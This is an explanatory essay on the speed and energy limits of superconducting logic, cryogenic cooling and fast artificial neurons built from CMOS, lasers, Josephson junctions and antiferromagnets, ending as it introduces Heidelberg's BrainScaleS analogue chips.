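Chilling a whole data centre might still save money if it cut electricity use enough, since wires conduct better and transistors leak less in the cold. Joshi (2025), in *Status and Outlook of Cryogenic Cooling for Compute*, worked through an example for DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. A conventional 5-megawatt data centre spends $4.4 million a year on electricity at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. If liquid nitrogen made its chips 45 times more efficient, they would need only 111 kilowatts, but the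 nitrogen boiled off by their heat would also cost about $4.4 million a year, even before counting heat that leaks in from the surroundings.

### Why a chip is slower than its transistors

Engineers rate a transistor's speed by its cut-off frequency, above which it stops amplifying current, or by the frequency above which it stops amplifying power. By the mid-2010s, laboratories had made silicon-germanium transistors that amplified power up to about 700 gigahertz and indium phosphide transistors that did so above 1,000 gigahertz. These devices are useful in radio and radar equipment, which can work with small signals.

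Logic is more demanding because a gate usually has to drive several others and swing its output all the way between 0 and 1. At the cut-off frequency a transistor delivers no more current than it receives, so it could not drive several gates. Heat is also a limit. A chart comparing technologies in *Lowering Latency in High-Speed Gate-Level-Pipelined Single Flux Quantum Datapath* (Fujimaki, Kashima and colleagues, 2023) shows that it restricts how densely designers can pack transistors, whether they are made from ordinary silicon or from faster compounds such as indium phosphide.

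The delay through a whole chain of gates limits the clock, even when each gate is fast. A designer can split the chain into shorter stages separated by storage elements, a method known as pipelining, but the storage elements add delay. If each adds 30 picoseconds and each gate takes 10, one stage of twenty gates takes 230 picoseconds and two stages of ten gates take 130 each. The clock can then run about 1.8 times as fast, but a signal now needs 260 picoseconds to pass through all twenty gates, so a calculation that has to wait for the result takes longer.

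Wires have not sped up along with transistors. The delay of a plain wire is roughly its resistance times its capacitance. If a wire shrinks to 0.7 times its size in every dimension, its capacitance also falls to 0.7 times its previous value, but its resistance rises by a factor of 1/0.7, so the delay stays the same while the gates at either end get faster. A wire that still has to cross the whole chip gets slower, because it becomes thinner without becoming shorter. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) reports that wire delays began to dominate in the mid-1990s. Designers can speed up a long wire by inserting amplifiers along it, but this uses more power.

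The clock signal needs wires too, and it has to reach storage elements all over the chip at nearly the same moment. Designers must set aside part of each cycle to cover differences in arrival time. Unlike most of the logic, the clock wires charge and discharge in every cycle, so they use a large share of the chip's power.

### Logic built from magnetic flux quanta

Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, offer a way around much of this charging and discharging. The switch in a superconducting circuit is a Josephson junction, two pieces of superconductor separated by a thin barrier. A small current crosses the barrier without any voltage. If the current exceeds a critical value, the quantum phase, a property that the electrons in a superconductor share, slips by one full turn across the junction, and a brief voltage pulse appears. The area under the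 pulse, its voltage added up over time, is always the same:

∫ V dt = Φ₀ ≈ 2.07 millivolt-picoseconds

Φ₀ is the magnetic flux quantum, the smallest amount of magnetic flux that a superconducting loop can hold. In single-flux-quantum (SFQ) logic, a pulse between two clock ticks means 1 and no pulse means 0. *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics* (Mustafa and Köse, 2026) describes a typical pulse as about 1 millivolt high and 2 picoseconds long. Superconducting lines carry the pulses between gates with almost no loss. Each switching of a junction takes about 10⁻¹⁹ joules, a ten-thousandth of the energy needed to charge the one-femtofarad load in the earlier example.

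The fastest SFQ circuit is a toggle flip-flop, a loop that holds either no flux quantum or one. The first input pulse puts a quantum into the loop. The next removes it and releases an output pulse, so pulses come out at half the rate they go in (Stony Brook University, *T flip-flop*). Chen, Rylyakov and colleagues (1999), in *Rapid single flux quantum T-flip flop operating up to 770 GHz*, ran such a device at 4.2 kelvin, the boiling point of helium.

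Chen and colleagues measured average voltages rather than counting individual pulses. Because every pulse has the same area, the average voltage equals Φ₀ times the pulse rate, or about 1.6 millivolts at 770 gigahertz. They checked that the output voltage was exactly half the input voltage. This is good evidence that the device divided by two on average, although an average would hardly reveal an occasional missed pulse. This kind of flip-flop also only halves a pulse rate.

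### Superconducting processors

Circuits that do more have slower clocks. Fujimaki and colleagues list several circuits that their group at Nagoya University and its partners built and tested. Nagaoka, Kashima and colleagues describe the 8-bit processor below in *A 57.2GHz 11.2mW 8-bit General Purpose Superconductor Microprocessor with Dual-Clocking Scheme*.

| Circuit | Josephson junctions | Highest clock rate |
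|---|---|---|
| Toggle flip-flop (Chen and colleagues) | about 5 | 770 GHz |
| 4-bit adder | 1,273 | 101 GHz |
| 8-bit arithmetic unit | 4,846 | 56 GHz |
| 4-bit processor | 25,403 | 32 GHz |
| 8-bit processor | 32,712 | 57.2 GHz |

The 8-bit processor's clock is about ten times as fast as that of the best desktop chips, but it does not calculate ten times as fast. SFQ pulses are so short that two almost never reach a gate together, so most designs clock every gate. Each gate collects its inputs between one tick and the next, then sends out its result on the second tick. An SFQ signal therefore needs twenty clock cycles to pass through twenty gates, while a silicon signal does so in one. *Magnetic Field-Mediated Superconducting Logic* (2026) gives SFQ circuits two clock rates: 50 gigahertz for single gates, and a slower rate for complete steps between registers, the small stores that hold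 a processor's working numbers. If the longest path between registers has twenty gates, the slower rate is 2.5 gigahertz.

Fujimaki and colleagues estimated that in a superconducting arithmetic unit and its registers, with a clock tick every 20 picoseconds, a number would take 760 to 980 picoseconds to pass through the unit, return to the registers and become available again. A program in which every step needs the previous result would therefore complete only 1.0 to 1.3 billion steps a second. An ordinary processor at 5 gigahertz can usually add two numbers and use the sum in the next cycle, 200 picoseconds later. The superconducting arithmetic unit alone has nine stages and takes 180 picoseconds, so a shortcut past the registers would make the two about equally fast.

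*Planar Josephson junctions for sensors and electronics* (2025) predicts that superconducting electronics will have much shorter latencies than semiconductors even at the same clock rate, because junctions switch in picoseconds. It gives 1 to 10 nanoseconds for semiconductor components, far longer than a gate delay in a current processor. The Nagoya estimate is the better guide because it covers a circuit that does arithmetic and stores the result.

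A team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ran into the same difficulty when it tried to design an SFQ version of a RISC-V processor, a standard type of conventional core (Michelogiannakis, Butko and colleagues, 2025, *Unconventional compute methods and future challenges for superconducting digital computing*). A direct translation would have needed a pipeline of at least a hundred stages, compared with fewer than thirty in the most aggressive current designs. The team could keep the pipeline busy by running many independent tasks through it, which raised throughput but did not speed up serial work. They concluded that an ordinary instruction processor was probably the wrong use for SFQ.

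Better clocking may recover some of the loss. *SuperSFQ*, a design study, reports that a new clocking scheme could give an SFQ processor up to 62.5 times the clock rate of conventional SFQ designs, though it would run a single serial task only 17 times as fast. Other researchers are developing SFQ gates that need no clock.

Memory is another weak point. Superconducting memory holds little data, so designers often pair SFQ logic with silicon memory, which needs signals hundreds of times larger than an SFQ pulse. The amplifiers Mustafa and Köse describe for this link run at a few gigahertz at most, and a combined memory they cite works at 1 gigahertz. A processor fetching a number from such a memory waits dozens of its own clock cycles.

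Higher clock rates would also make distance a problem. *Planar Josephson junctions* gives about 100 gigahertz as a feasible target for the near future. At 200 gigahertz, a clock cycle lasts 5 picoseconds, and even light in a vacuum travels only 1.5 millimetres in that time. The Nagoya processor is about 6 millimetres on each side and has 32,712 junctions, while a modern silicon processor has billions of transistors. *Inductorless Fast Phase Logic* (2026) proposes a way to make superconducting circuits a hundred times denser, which would also shorten the distances.

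Snowcap Compute, a company that grew out of the Belgian research centre imec, is developing superconducting AI chips despite these problems. *Programmable superconducting neuron with intrinsic in-memory computation and dual-timescale plasticity* (2026) describes artificial neurons tested with a 44-gigahertz clock. Neural networks suit the technology better than ordinary programs do, because much of their arithmetic can run in parallel.

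### The energy needed for cooling

A refrigerator has to pump the heat of a superconducting chip from about 4 kelvin up to room temperature. Thermodynamics sets the least work W for each unit of heat Q:

W/Q = (T_room − T_cold) / T_cold = (300 − 4.2) / 4.2 ≈ 70

So even a perfect machine would need 70 watts for each watt of heat it removed. Real machines need several times more, and small ones need the most. Hasan (2023), in *Lecture on Cryogenics*, gives about 250 watts per watt for a large helium refrigerator at 4.5 kelvin. The coolers common in quantum computing need about 1,500, according to *Enabling Technologies for Scalable Superconducting Quantum Computing* (2025). *Cooling power analysis of a small scale 4 K pulse tube cryocooler* (2023) reports 240 milliwatts of cooling for 1.3 kilowatts of electricity, or about 5,400 watts per watt, and ranks this among the best results for a machine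 of its size.

SFQ logic uses 10⁻¹⁹ joules per switching event before cooling. With a large refrigerator, the total would be 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, a fortieth of the energy in the one-femtofarad example. With the small cooler, it would be about half the energy in that example, so most of the advantage would be gone.

The processors built so far use much more energy than the ideal. At 11.2 milliwatts and 57.2 gigahertz, the Nagoya processor uses about 6 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per junction per cycle, about 60 times the energy of one switching event. Michelogiannakis and colleagues list as a drawback of this type of logic its high static power, which a circuit uses whether or not it switches. Including cooling, the processor uses about 2.8 watts with a large refrigerator, or 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules per junction per cycle, and about 60 watts with the small cooler. On these figures, it has no clear energy advantage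 over silicon. Newer kinds of SFQ logic remove the static power but need more junctions.

The refrigerator also has to remove heat that does not come from the logic. The junctions need a steady current, which warms the wires that carry it, and cables to the outside conduct heat inwards. In *Efficient Superconductor Arithmetic Logic Unit for Ultra-Fast Computing* (2023), the experimenters fitted their cooler with flexible metal braids to keep vibration away from the chip, and the braids alone cut the cooling capacity from 500 to 250 milliwatts.

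Speed and energy trade off in superconducting circuits as well. Fujimaki and colleagues' low-voltage arithmetic unit runs at 30 gigahertz instead of 56 but does about 2.7 times as many operations per joule. A prototype processor called MANA saves much more energy by switching its junctions gradually. eeNews Europe's *Prototype microprocessor uses superconductor devices* gives its switching energy as 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per junction, about a seventieth of the usual SFQ figure. MANA's designers ran individual execution units at up to 2.5 gigahertz but demonstrated the complete processor at only 100 kilohertz.

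## Laboratory tests of single artificial neurons, from kilohertz to gigahertz and beyond

An artificial neuron is a much smaller circuit than a processor. It may consist of eight transistors, one laser or a sliver of magnetic material, and it usually has no clock. Engineers have reported artificial neurons that fire at rates from a hundred to billions of times a second. Some engineers measured these rates on devices they had built, while others calculated them in simulations.

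Like the leaky integrate-and-fire model, each of these devices integrates its inputs in some physical quantity, fires when that quantity crosses a threshold, and then resets. The shortest time between two spikes is therefore

T = t_integrate + t_fire + t_reset

and the highest firing rate is 1/T. A very short spike doesn't guarantee a high firing rate, because the reset can take much longer than the spike.

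### CMOS circuits

CMOS is the standard technology for digital chips, but it can also be used for analogue neurons. Besrour, Lavoie and colleagues (2024), in *A 1.6-fJ/Spike Subthreshold Analog Spiking Neuron in 28 nm CMOS*, built a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron from eight transistors. Two of them copy the input current onto a 3.47-femtofarad capacitor, raising its voltage. When the voltage reaches the switching point of an inverter (a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0), this inverter and a second one flip and the output goes high, which is the spike. The high output turns on a transistor that drains the capacitor, so the output falls again and the cycle restarts. Between spikes, the reset transistors let a little charge escape, which provides the leak.

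The team tested 20 chips at a supply voltage of 0.25 volts. The neuron fired at 10 kilohertz with an input of about 10 picoamperes and at 300 kilohertz with 10 nanoamperes, so a thousandfold increase in current raised the firing rate only thirtyfold. At the highest current, the capacitor takes less than 0.1 microseconds to charge, but the spike lasts about 1 microsecond and the whole cycle takes 3.3 microseconds, so the time spent firing and resetting limits the firing rate.

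Besrour and colleagues calculated the energy per spike by dividing the power drawn from the supply by the firing rate. They got 3.3 femtojoules with a weak input and 1.61 femtojoules at best (one femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules). The capacitor stores only ½CV² ≈ 0.11 femtojoules when charged to the full supply voltage, so the rest of the circuit uses most of the energy.

This neuron's spike is about a thousand times shorter than a typical biological one. Its highest firing rate is 300 times the 1,000 hertz that mossy fibre endings in the cerebellum reach for a few milliseconds.

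Faster CMOS neurons exist, but they use more energy. In Besrour and colleagues' comparison, a 65-nanometre design running at 0.2 volts reaches 15.6 kilohertz and uses 2 femtojoules per spike. Another 65-nanometre design, running at 1 volt, reaches 1.9 megahertz and uses 2 picojoules (10⁻¹² joules) per spike. The second design is about 120 times as fast and uses a thousand times the energy per spike, partly because its capacitor is a hundred times larger.

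Many designers want their neurons to be slow. In *Ultra-Low-Power FDSOI Neural Circuits for Extreme-Edge Neuromorphic Intelligence* (2020), Rubino, Livanelioglu and colleagues, like Mead, want a circuit's time constants to match the signals it processes, which for speech, gestures and signals from the body means milliseconds to seconds. Slow circuits are hard to build in modern silicon because small transistors leak more current than such circuits should use. Rubino and colleagues simulated a synapse that works with femtoampere currents and has a time constant of up to six seconds. Because many CMOS neurons are slow by design, their rates are a poor guide to how fast silicon could go.

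### Transistors that do the integrating themselves

Some designs let charge build up inside a transistor instead of in a capacitor. The transistor sits on a layer of insulator, so its body, the silicon under the gate, has no connection to the rest of the chip. The charge consists of holes, which are gaps left by missing electrons and behave like positive charges.

In *Band-to-Band Tunneling based Ultra-Energy Efficient Silicon Neuron*, Chavan, Dutta and colleagues (2019) produced the holes by quantum tunnelling. With about 1 volt on the drain (the terminal through which electrons leave the transistor), electrons tunnel from the body into the drain and leave holes behind. The holes raise the body's voltage, and some leak away. At the threshold, a separate circuit emits a spike and connects the body to ground, which clears the holes.

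The experimenters measured the integration on a fabricated 32-nanometre transistor. An oscilloscope would have disturbed the voltage of the transistor's body, so they charged the body for different lengths of time and compared the transistor's current before and after. The current rose with the charging time, and they calculated a firing rate from the time it took to reach a level they had chosen. They only designed the circuit that fires and resets, and its 3.2 femtojoules per spike came from a simulation. In a later comparison, Motaman, Sharif and Banad nevertheless list the whole result as experimental, at 150 kilohertz (*Design and Performance Analysis of an Ultra-Low Power Integrate-and-Fire Neuron Circuit*, 2024).

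An earlier neuron from the same group used impact ionisation, in which a strong electric field accelerates electrons until they knock others loose. Less than 0.1% of the current through the transistor produces holes this way, and the neuron needed 35 picojoules per spike, about 10,000 times as much as the tunnelling design. Its speed is uncertain because Motaman and colleagues list it at 20 megahertz, but Kamal and Singh (2019), in *Ultra-Low Energy and High Speed LIF Neuron*, say the transistor's body takes microseconds to charge.

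Kamal and Singh designed the impact-ionisation neuron with a reported rate in the gigahertz range. The corner of its L-shaped gate concentrates the electric field, so ionisation starts at 1.68 volts instead of 2.85. Holes collect in the body and make it easier for electrons to enter, and these electrons create more holes. This feedback resembles the opening of sodium channels in a nerve membrane. The current grows until it passes a preset level, which counts as the spike.

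The device has only run in a two-dimensional simulation. It took 140 picoseconds to integrate and fire, then another 700 picoseconds with the drain grounded to flush out the holes. One spike every 840 picoseconds is a rate of 1.2 gigahertz. The device can't reset itself, so the simulation switched the drain off and on from outside. A working neuron would need an additional circuit to detect when the device reaches its threshold and switch the drain within a fraction of a nanosecond.

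Kamal and Singh calculated their energy figure of 0.18 picojoules by multiplying the voltage, the spike's duration and the threshold current, so it leaves this circuit out. Even so, at 1.2 gigahertz it amounts to 0.2 milliwatts, more than 400,000 times the power of the 28-nanometre neuron for 4,000 times the firing rate.

Motaman and colleagues simulated a neuron made from side-contacted field-effect diodes. These have two gates next to each other and can act as either kind of CMOS transistor or as a diode, depending on the gate voltages. Pulses of 250 nanoamperes charge a capacitor of one femtofarad, and the neuron fires after the fifth. The simulated firing rate is about 20 megahertz, with 0.964 femtojoules per spike according to the formula

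E = (1 / (T f)) ∫ I_synaptic V_membrane dt

Here T is the length of the simulation and f is the firing rate. The formula covers only the energy that the input delivers to the capacitor. Motaman and colleagues separately report a power of 44 nanowatts for the inverters that shape the output. At 20 million spikes a second, this adds 2.2 femtojoules to each spike and more than triples the total energy per spike.

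The same comparison includes a simulated transistor neuron at 860 megahertz and 130 femtojoules. The fastest fabricated neuron in the comparison is the impact-ionisation neuron, whose 20 megahertz figure is disputed. Engineers could probably build a gigahertz neuron from transistors, since ordinary logic gates switch in about ten picoseconds, but these designs are not evidence that anyone has done so.

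### Memristive and phase-transition devices

A memristive device is a resistor whose resistance depends on the current that has already passed through it. One type uses the phase-change materials found in some computer memories. These materials conduct poorly when their atoms are disordered and well when they are crystalline. Each input pulse warms a disordered spot and crystallises a little more of it, so the resistance falls step by step. When the resistance has fallen far enough, a circuit emits a spike and sends a strong pulse that melts the spot. The spot then cools too quickly to crystallise, which returns the neuron to its initial high resistance.

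Published figures for this kind of neuron are unreliable. For the same phase-change neuron of 2016, Chavan and colleagues list 30 picojoules per spike, and Kamal and Singh list 5. Motaman and colleagues give 5 in their text and 30 in their table, where they class the result as a simulation with firing rates from 10 hertz to 10 megahertz. One comparison lists 10 picojoules for a manganese oxide neuron, and another lists 4.8 for the same neuron. Repeated melting also wears out the material. A cell that survived a trillion resets would last only about 28 hours at 10 megahertz.

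Other oxides, such as vanadium dioxide, switch abruptly from insulator to metal when they get hot enough. When such a device is connected to a charging capacitor, the rising voltage heats it until it turns metallic and discharges the capacitor in a pulse. It then resets itself by cooling back into an insulator, but it can't fire again until the heat has escaped. Chavan and colleagues object that devices like these need materials that ordinary chip factories don't use.

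### Excitable lasers

Lasers have produced the fastest measured results at room temperature. A laser neuron usually has two sections. An electric current supplies energy to the gain section, which amplifies light. The other section, the saturable absorber, absorbs weak light but becomes transparent to strong light. Inputs add to the energy stored in the gain section, and this energy gradually drains away. When the light is strong enough to make the absorber transparent, the laser releases the stored energy in a single flash. It then stays dark until the current has recharged the gain section.

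*Nonlinear Photonic Neuromorphic Chips for Spiking Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports tests of a fabricated laser of this type. The laser spiked only when the input exceeded a threshold, and the size of the spikes did not depend on the input. The designers had raised the laser's highest pulse rate from 2 to 5 gigahertz, cut the current it needs to start lasing from 86 to 28 milliamperes and reduced its area from 0.45 to 0.075 square millimetres. *Hardware-aware Lightweight Photonic Spiking Neural Network for Pattern Classification* (2025) describes a chip with 16 such lasers side by side that served as the spiking layer of a small network.

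The laser flashes by itself at 5 gigahertz when the current is high enough. When used as a neuron, it runs just below that current and flashes when it receives an input. The 5 gigahertz figure is therefore better read as a rough ceiling on the firing rate than as a demonstration that the laser can respond to five billion inputs a second.

These lasers are also large and use a lot of power. Each takes up about 2,000 times the area of the 28-nanometre CMOS neuron. At 1 volt, a low assumption, the starting current alone uses 28 milliwatts. That is 5.6 picojoules per flash at 5 gigahertz, and more if the laser flashes less often, because the current has to keep flowing. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, 2025) likewise puts ordinary chip lasers at a few picojoules per bit and describes efforts to make them a hundred times smaller.

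A fast neuron must also be able to pass its signal on to others. *A Laser Spiking Neuron in a Photonic Integrated Circuit* (2020) reports a fabricated laser that summed excitatory and inhibitory inputs arriving on several wavelengths and could restore pulses well enough to feed another layer. Its designers calculated that it could perform a trillion multiply-and-add operations a second, using 260 femtojoules for each. These figures imply that one neuron would use 0.26 watts at full speed, over 1% of the power a human brain uses.

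More recently, researchers have aimed to connect the lasers. *Spiking Photonic Neurons Based on Two-Section InP Quantum-Well Lasers Integrated on Silicon* (2026) describes laser neurons placed on silicon, where low-loss light channels can act as synapses, and examines which laser dimensions give stable spiking. The experimenters recorded the spikes with an 8-gigahertz oscilloscope, which blurs anything much shorter than 40 picoseconds.

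### The laser "a billion times faster than nature"

The best-known claim about a laser neuron is that one from a group at the Chinese University of Hong Kong processes signals a billion times as fast as a biological neuron. The scientific society Optica published the claim in *Laser-based artificial neuron mimics nerve cell functions at lightning speed* (2024). The laser handles 10 gigabaud, or ten billion signal values a second, so the claim implies that a biological neuron handles only ten a second. Compared with a mossy fibre ending that fires 1,000 spikes a second, the laser would be ten million times as fast.

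The device also doesn't spike. Nie, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated laser graded neuron enabling high-speed reservoir computing without a feedback loop*, call it a graded neuron because its output varies smoothly with its input, as a fly's photoreceptor does. Spiking lasers are slower because they have to recover after each flash. The team avoided this delay by sending the signal into the absorber instead of the gain section.

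The team tested a single laser by feeding it a series of values. Each response still contained traces of earlier inputs, so the laser could act as many neurons in turn. A trained output stage then combined the responses, a method known as reservoir computing. The system detected irregular heartbeats with 98.4% accuracy and recognised handwritten digits with 92.3%. According to Optica, it processed 100 million heartbeats a second, which works out at 100 signal values per heartbeat. That rate is a good measure of one laser's throughput, but it doesn't show how fast a network of them would be. Chaoran Huang, who led the team, says connecting several lasers is a next step.

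Small optical networks that do not use spikes can respond very quickly. Brunner and colleagues cite a photonic chip that classifies an image in 570 picoseconds, though only in fairly simple tasks.

### Josephson junctions and antiferromagnets

The shortest spikes come from devices that follow the same equation as a pendulum. Suppose a steady twist holds a pendulum close to the top of its circle. A small kick makes it wobble and settle back. A larger kick carries it over the top, and it swings around once and returns to its starting position. The kick represents the input, the swing the spike, and the return the reset.

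In a Josephson junction, the quantum phase takes the place of the pendulum's angle. The junction carries a steady current just below its critical value. When inputs push the current past that value, the phase makes one full turn and the junction releases a voltage pulse about 2 picoseconds long. The programmable superconducting neuron of 2026 that ran with a 44-gigahertz clock uses Josephson junctions. A neuron contains several junctions, so it uses more than the 10⁻¹⁹ joules of a single switching event, even without counting the energy for cooling.

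Bradley, Louis and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial neurons based on antiferromagnetic auto-oscillators as a platform for neuromorphic computing*, explain how a magnetic material could do the same at room temperature. In an antiferromagnet, neighbouring atoms act as tiny magnets that point in opposite directions, and the strong force between them allows very fast rotation. The proposed neuron is a piece of nickel oxide 5 nanometres thick, 10 wide and 40 long, on a strip of platinum. A current I through the platinum twists the magnetisation by an angle φ:

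(1/ω_ex) φ̈ + α φ̇ + (ω_e/2) sin 2φ = σI

The first term acts as inertia and the second as friction. The third pulls the magnetisation back towards its preferred direction, as gravity pulls back a pendulum, and σ measures how strongly the current twists the magnetisation. The output voltage is proportional to the speed of rotation, so a half turn produces one spike.

In the team's simulations, a steady current of 198 microamperes held the neuron just below the 203 microamperes at which it would rotate continuously. An extra pulse of 10 microamperes produced no spike, but one of 20 microamperes triggered a spike after about 10 picoseconds. The spikes last roughly 1 to 3 picoseconds and reach about 100 microvolts.

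The neuron takes far longer to recover than to spike. In a simulation with more friction, it did not respond to a second input that came 102.3 picoseconds after the first. It did respond when the gap was 102.4 picoseconds, but with a delay of about 400 picoseconds. It needed a gap of 185 picoseconds to respond as promptly as before. That allows 5.4 billion normal responses a second, compared with about 300 billion if 3-picosecond spikes could follow one another immediately. Less friction would shorten the recovery.

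The energy estimate also depends on the firing rate. The steady current uses about 4 microwatts. Bradley and colleagues multiply this power by 100 picoseconds to get roughly a femtojoule per synaptic operation. If the neuron fired only a million times a second, the same current would use about 4 picojoules per spike.

Nobody had built such a neuron when Bradley and colleagues wrote. The magnetic layer has to be a single crystal with the right orientation and a clean boundary with the platinum, which is hard to make at this size. *Ultra-fast artificial neuron* (2018) had proposed the device from calculations, and *Spin-Torque-driven Terahertz Auto Oscillations in Non-Collinear Coplanar Antiferromagnets* (2021) simulated two coupled neurons. *Electric-Field-Controlled Antiferromagnetic Spintronic Devices* (2021) described the idea as awaiting experimental tests. A later review, *Spintronic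 devices and applications using noncollinear chiral antiferromagnets* (2024), cites the simulation when it reports that such neurons use about a femtojoule per spike.

In the closest experiment, Zubáč, Surýnek and colleagues heated an antiferromagnetic memory device with two laser pulses and found that it switched only when its temperature passed a threshold (*Neuromorphic information processing using ultrafast heat dynamics and quench switching*, 2024). The device therefore adds up inputs over a short time, but it responds with a lasting change in resistance instead of a spike.

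### The results compared

The energies below are per spike and leave out cooling and connections to other neurons.

| Device | Rate or spike width | Energy per spike | Temperature | Neurons connected | Measured or simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm CMOS circuit (Besrour and colleagues) | 300 kHz; 1 µs | 1.61 fJ | Room | 1 | Measured on 20 chips |
| Tunnelling transistor (Chavan and colleagues) | 150 kHz | 3.2 fJ | Room | 1 | Integration measured; firing circuit and energy simulated |
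| Side-contacted diodes (Motaman and colleagues) | 20 MHz | 0.96 fJ, input only | Room | 1 | Simulated |
| Impact-ionisation transistor (Kamal and Singh) | 1.2 GHz | 180 fJ | Room | 1 | Simulated |
| Phase-change cell of 2016 | 10 Hz to 10 MHz | 5,000 or 30,000 fJ | Room | Not given in the comparisons | Listed as simulated |
| Laser with saturable absorber | 5 GHz, flashing by itself | About 5,600 fJ, estimated from the starting current | Room | 16 in one layer | Rate measured |
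| Hong Kong graded laser (Nie and colleagues) | 10 billion values per second | Does not spike | Room | 1 | Measured |
| Single Josephson junction | 2 ps | 0.0001 fJ | About 4 K | None; switching element only | Typical of fabricated devices |
| Antiferromagnetic neuron (Bradley and colleagues) | 1 to 3 ps | About 1 fJ at full rate | Room | Small circuits | Simulated |

### What the energy per spike leaves out

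Designers usually measure energy per spike by driving a neuron with a strong, constant input. In *Computing with hardware neurons*, Dytckov and Daneshtalab (2016) consider this test unrepresentative because a neuron in a network receives scattered inputs and loses some of their charge to leakage before it fires, so it needs more input per spike. The test also omits the circuits that turn a stored synaptic weight, the strength of a connection, into a current. Dytckov and Daneshtalab recommend instead measuring energy per synaptic event, meaning one spike arriving at one neuron.

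Dytckov and Daneshtalab simulated a network around a published neuron that used 0.25 picojoules per spike. The wiring between neurons, the memory for the weights and the circuits that inject current raised the total to 13 picojoules, 52 times as much. Newer manufacturing processes would reduce that overhead, but if it stayed the same, the 28-nanometre neuron would account for only about a ten-thousandth of the total energy, and making it more efficient would hardly matter.

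They also compared complete systems on the simple task of finding edges in a small image. The spiking systems used roughly 10 to 100 times as much energy as those with ordinary artificial neurons, mainly because they needed a long series of spikes to represent each number.

Comparisons with the brain depend on what the energy of a spike includes. Brunner and colleagues put a biological spike at about one femtojoule, which would mean the best CMOS neurons use about as much energy as real ones. Lennie's energy budget for the human cortex gives 0.2 nanojoules, 200,000 times as much, because it includes carrying the spike along the axon and its effects at all the synapses. If the spike reaches 5,000 synapses, that is about 40 femtojoules per synapse. IBM's TrueNorth, a digital neuromorphic chip, uses 26 picojoules per synaptic event by Dytckov and Daneshtalab's figures, about 650 times as much.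 So a silicon neuron may use far more energy than a living one when it is connected to others, even though it uses far less in isolation.

### Fan-out and memory

Fan-out is the number of inputs that one output drives. A cortical neuron sends each spike to thousands of synapses, but few of the artificial neurons in these tests drive even one other device.

When wires connect the neurons, every synapse adds capacitance. If each one adds one femtofarad, including its share of the wire, a thousand synapses add a picofarad. Charging that to 0.25 volts takes 63 femtojoules, about 40 times what the 28-nanometre neuron uses to produce a spike. If the neuron could supply 10 nanoamperes, charging would take 25 microseconds, although the spike lasts only 1 microsecond. A larger output transistor would shorten the delay but not reduce the energy needed. A gigahertz neuron would need 10 milliamperes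 to charge the same load to 1 volt in 100 picoseconds.

Light avoids the charging, but a laser has to share its output among all the receivers. Brunner and colleagues estimate that a detector needs about 1,000 photons, or 0.13 femtojoules. A thousand detectors therefore need at least 0.13 picojoules per spike. At 5 gigahertz, that is at least 0.65 milliwatts of light, which a chip laser could provide. It is harder to fit a thousand light paths, detectors and adjustable weights around each neuron. Sending signals on different wavelengths through the same light path saves space, but the main telecommunications band has room for only about 430 wavelengths spaced 10 gigahertz apart.

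A pulse from a Josephson junction is normally strong enough to drive only one other gate, so designers copy it with splitters, each of which turns one pulse into two. Turning one pulse into a thousand takes 999 splitters. At three junctions per splitter, that is about 3,000 junctions, nearly a tenth of the number in the 8-bit Nagoya processor.

The simulated antiferromagnetic neuron might not drive even one neighbour. Its 100-microvolt spike would push about one microampere through the next neuron's platinum strip, which has a resistance of about 100 ohms, but in Bradley and colleagues' example that neuron needs a pulse of 18 microamperes to fire. The next neuron would have to be kept much closer to its threshold, or the circuit would need an amplifier. Bradley and colleagues suggest replacing the platinum with a material that could raise the spike to about 10 millivolts.

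Every connection also needs a stored weight, which must be read from memory each time a spike arrives. A neuron with a thousand inputs, each receiving a billion spikes a second, needs a trillion reads a second. At one byte per weight, that is a terabyte a second for a single neuron. The main memory of an Nvidia H100 delivers a little over three terabytes a second.

The alternative is to store each weight at its synapse, as the brain does, but this takes a lot of space. In one 90-nanometre CMOS design that Dytckov and Daneshtalab list, the neuron occupies 442 square micrometres and a synapse that can learn occupies 4,823. A thousand such synapses would cover almost five square millimetres. Newer devices can be smaller and switch quickly, but their arrays still contain few synapses. *Brain-like synapse chip computes at 'lightning speed', dissolves in mins* (Uko, 2026) describes a printed array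 of 100 artificial synapses that switch in nanoseconds.

Optical weights can be very slow to change. Brunner and colleagues note that the most common commercial filter for setting the strength of each wavelength takes half a second to settle. The filter can pass fast signals while its settings stay fixed, but a 5-gigahertz laser could flash 2.5 billion times before a new setting takes effect. A network that has to learn as it runs would spend nearly all its time waiting for its weights to settle.

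## Analogue chips that run neural networks a thousand times faster than biology

Physicists at Heidelberg University in Germany have built chips on which whole networks of artificial neurons run 1,000 or 10,000 times as fast as the biological networks they model. These systems, called BrainScaleS, are better evidence about fast brains than tests of single neurons, because their speed includes the communication between neurons.

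### How small capacitors make a neuron fast

Without input, the leaky integrate-and-fire equation reduces to

C dV/dt = g(E − V)

Here E is the resting voltage (zero in the earlier version) and g is the leak conductance, equal to 1/R, so the time constant RC becomes

τ = C/g

A cell with a capacitance of 100 picofarads and a conductance of 10 nanosiemens has a time constant of 10 milliseconds. A circuit with a capacitance of 1 picofarad and a conductance of 100 nanosiemens has a time constant of 10 microseconds. Its capacitance is a hundred times smaller and its conductance ten times larger, so its voltage changes a thousand times faster.

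Measuring time in units of τ removes C and g from the equation, so the cell and the circuit go through the same voltages at different speeds. A whole network also goes through the same voltages faster if its designers shorten all the other durations in it by the same factor, including how long synaptic currents last, how long a neuron takes to recover after a spike and how long spikes take to reach other neurons.

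The Heidelberg group calls this approach physical emulation, because the voltage on a real capacitor follows the equation by itself. All the neurons evolve simultaneously, so the speed-up factor stays the same however large the network is. However, each neuron needs its own circuit, because analogue neurons run continuously and cannot share a circuit by using it in turn, as neurons on a digital chip can.

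Faster circuits can also use smaller capacitors, which leaves room for more neurons on a chip. *Characterization of Off-wafer Pulse Communication in BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) attributes the denser circuits of the first BrainScaleS system to its high speed-up.

### Two generations of BrainScaleS

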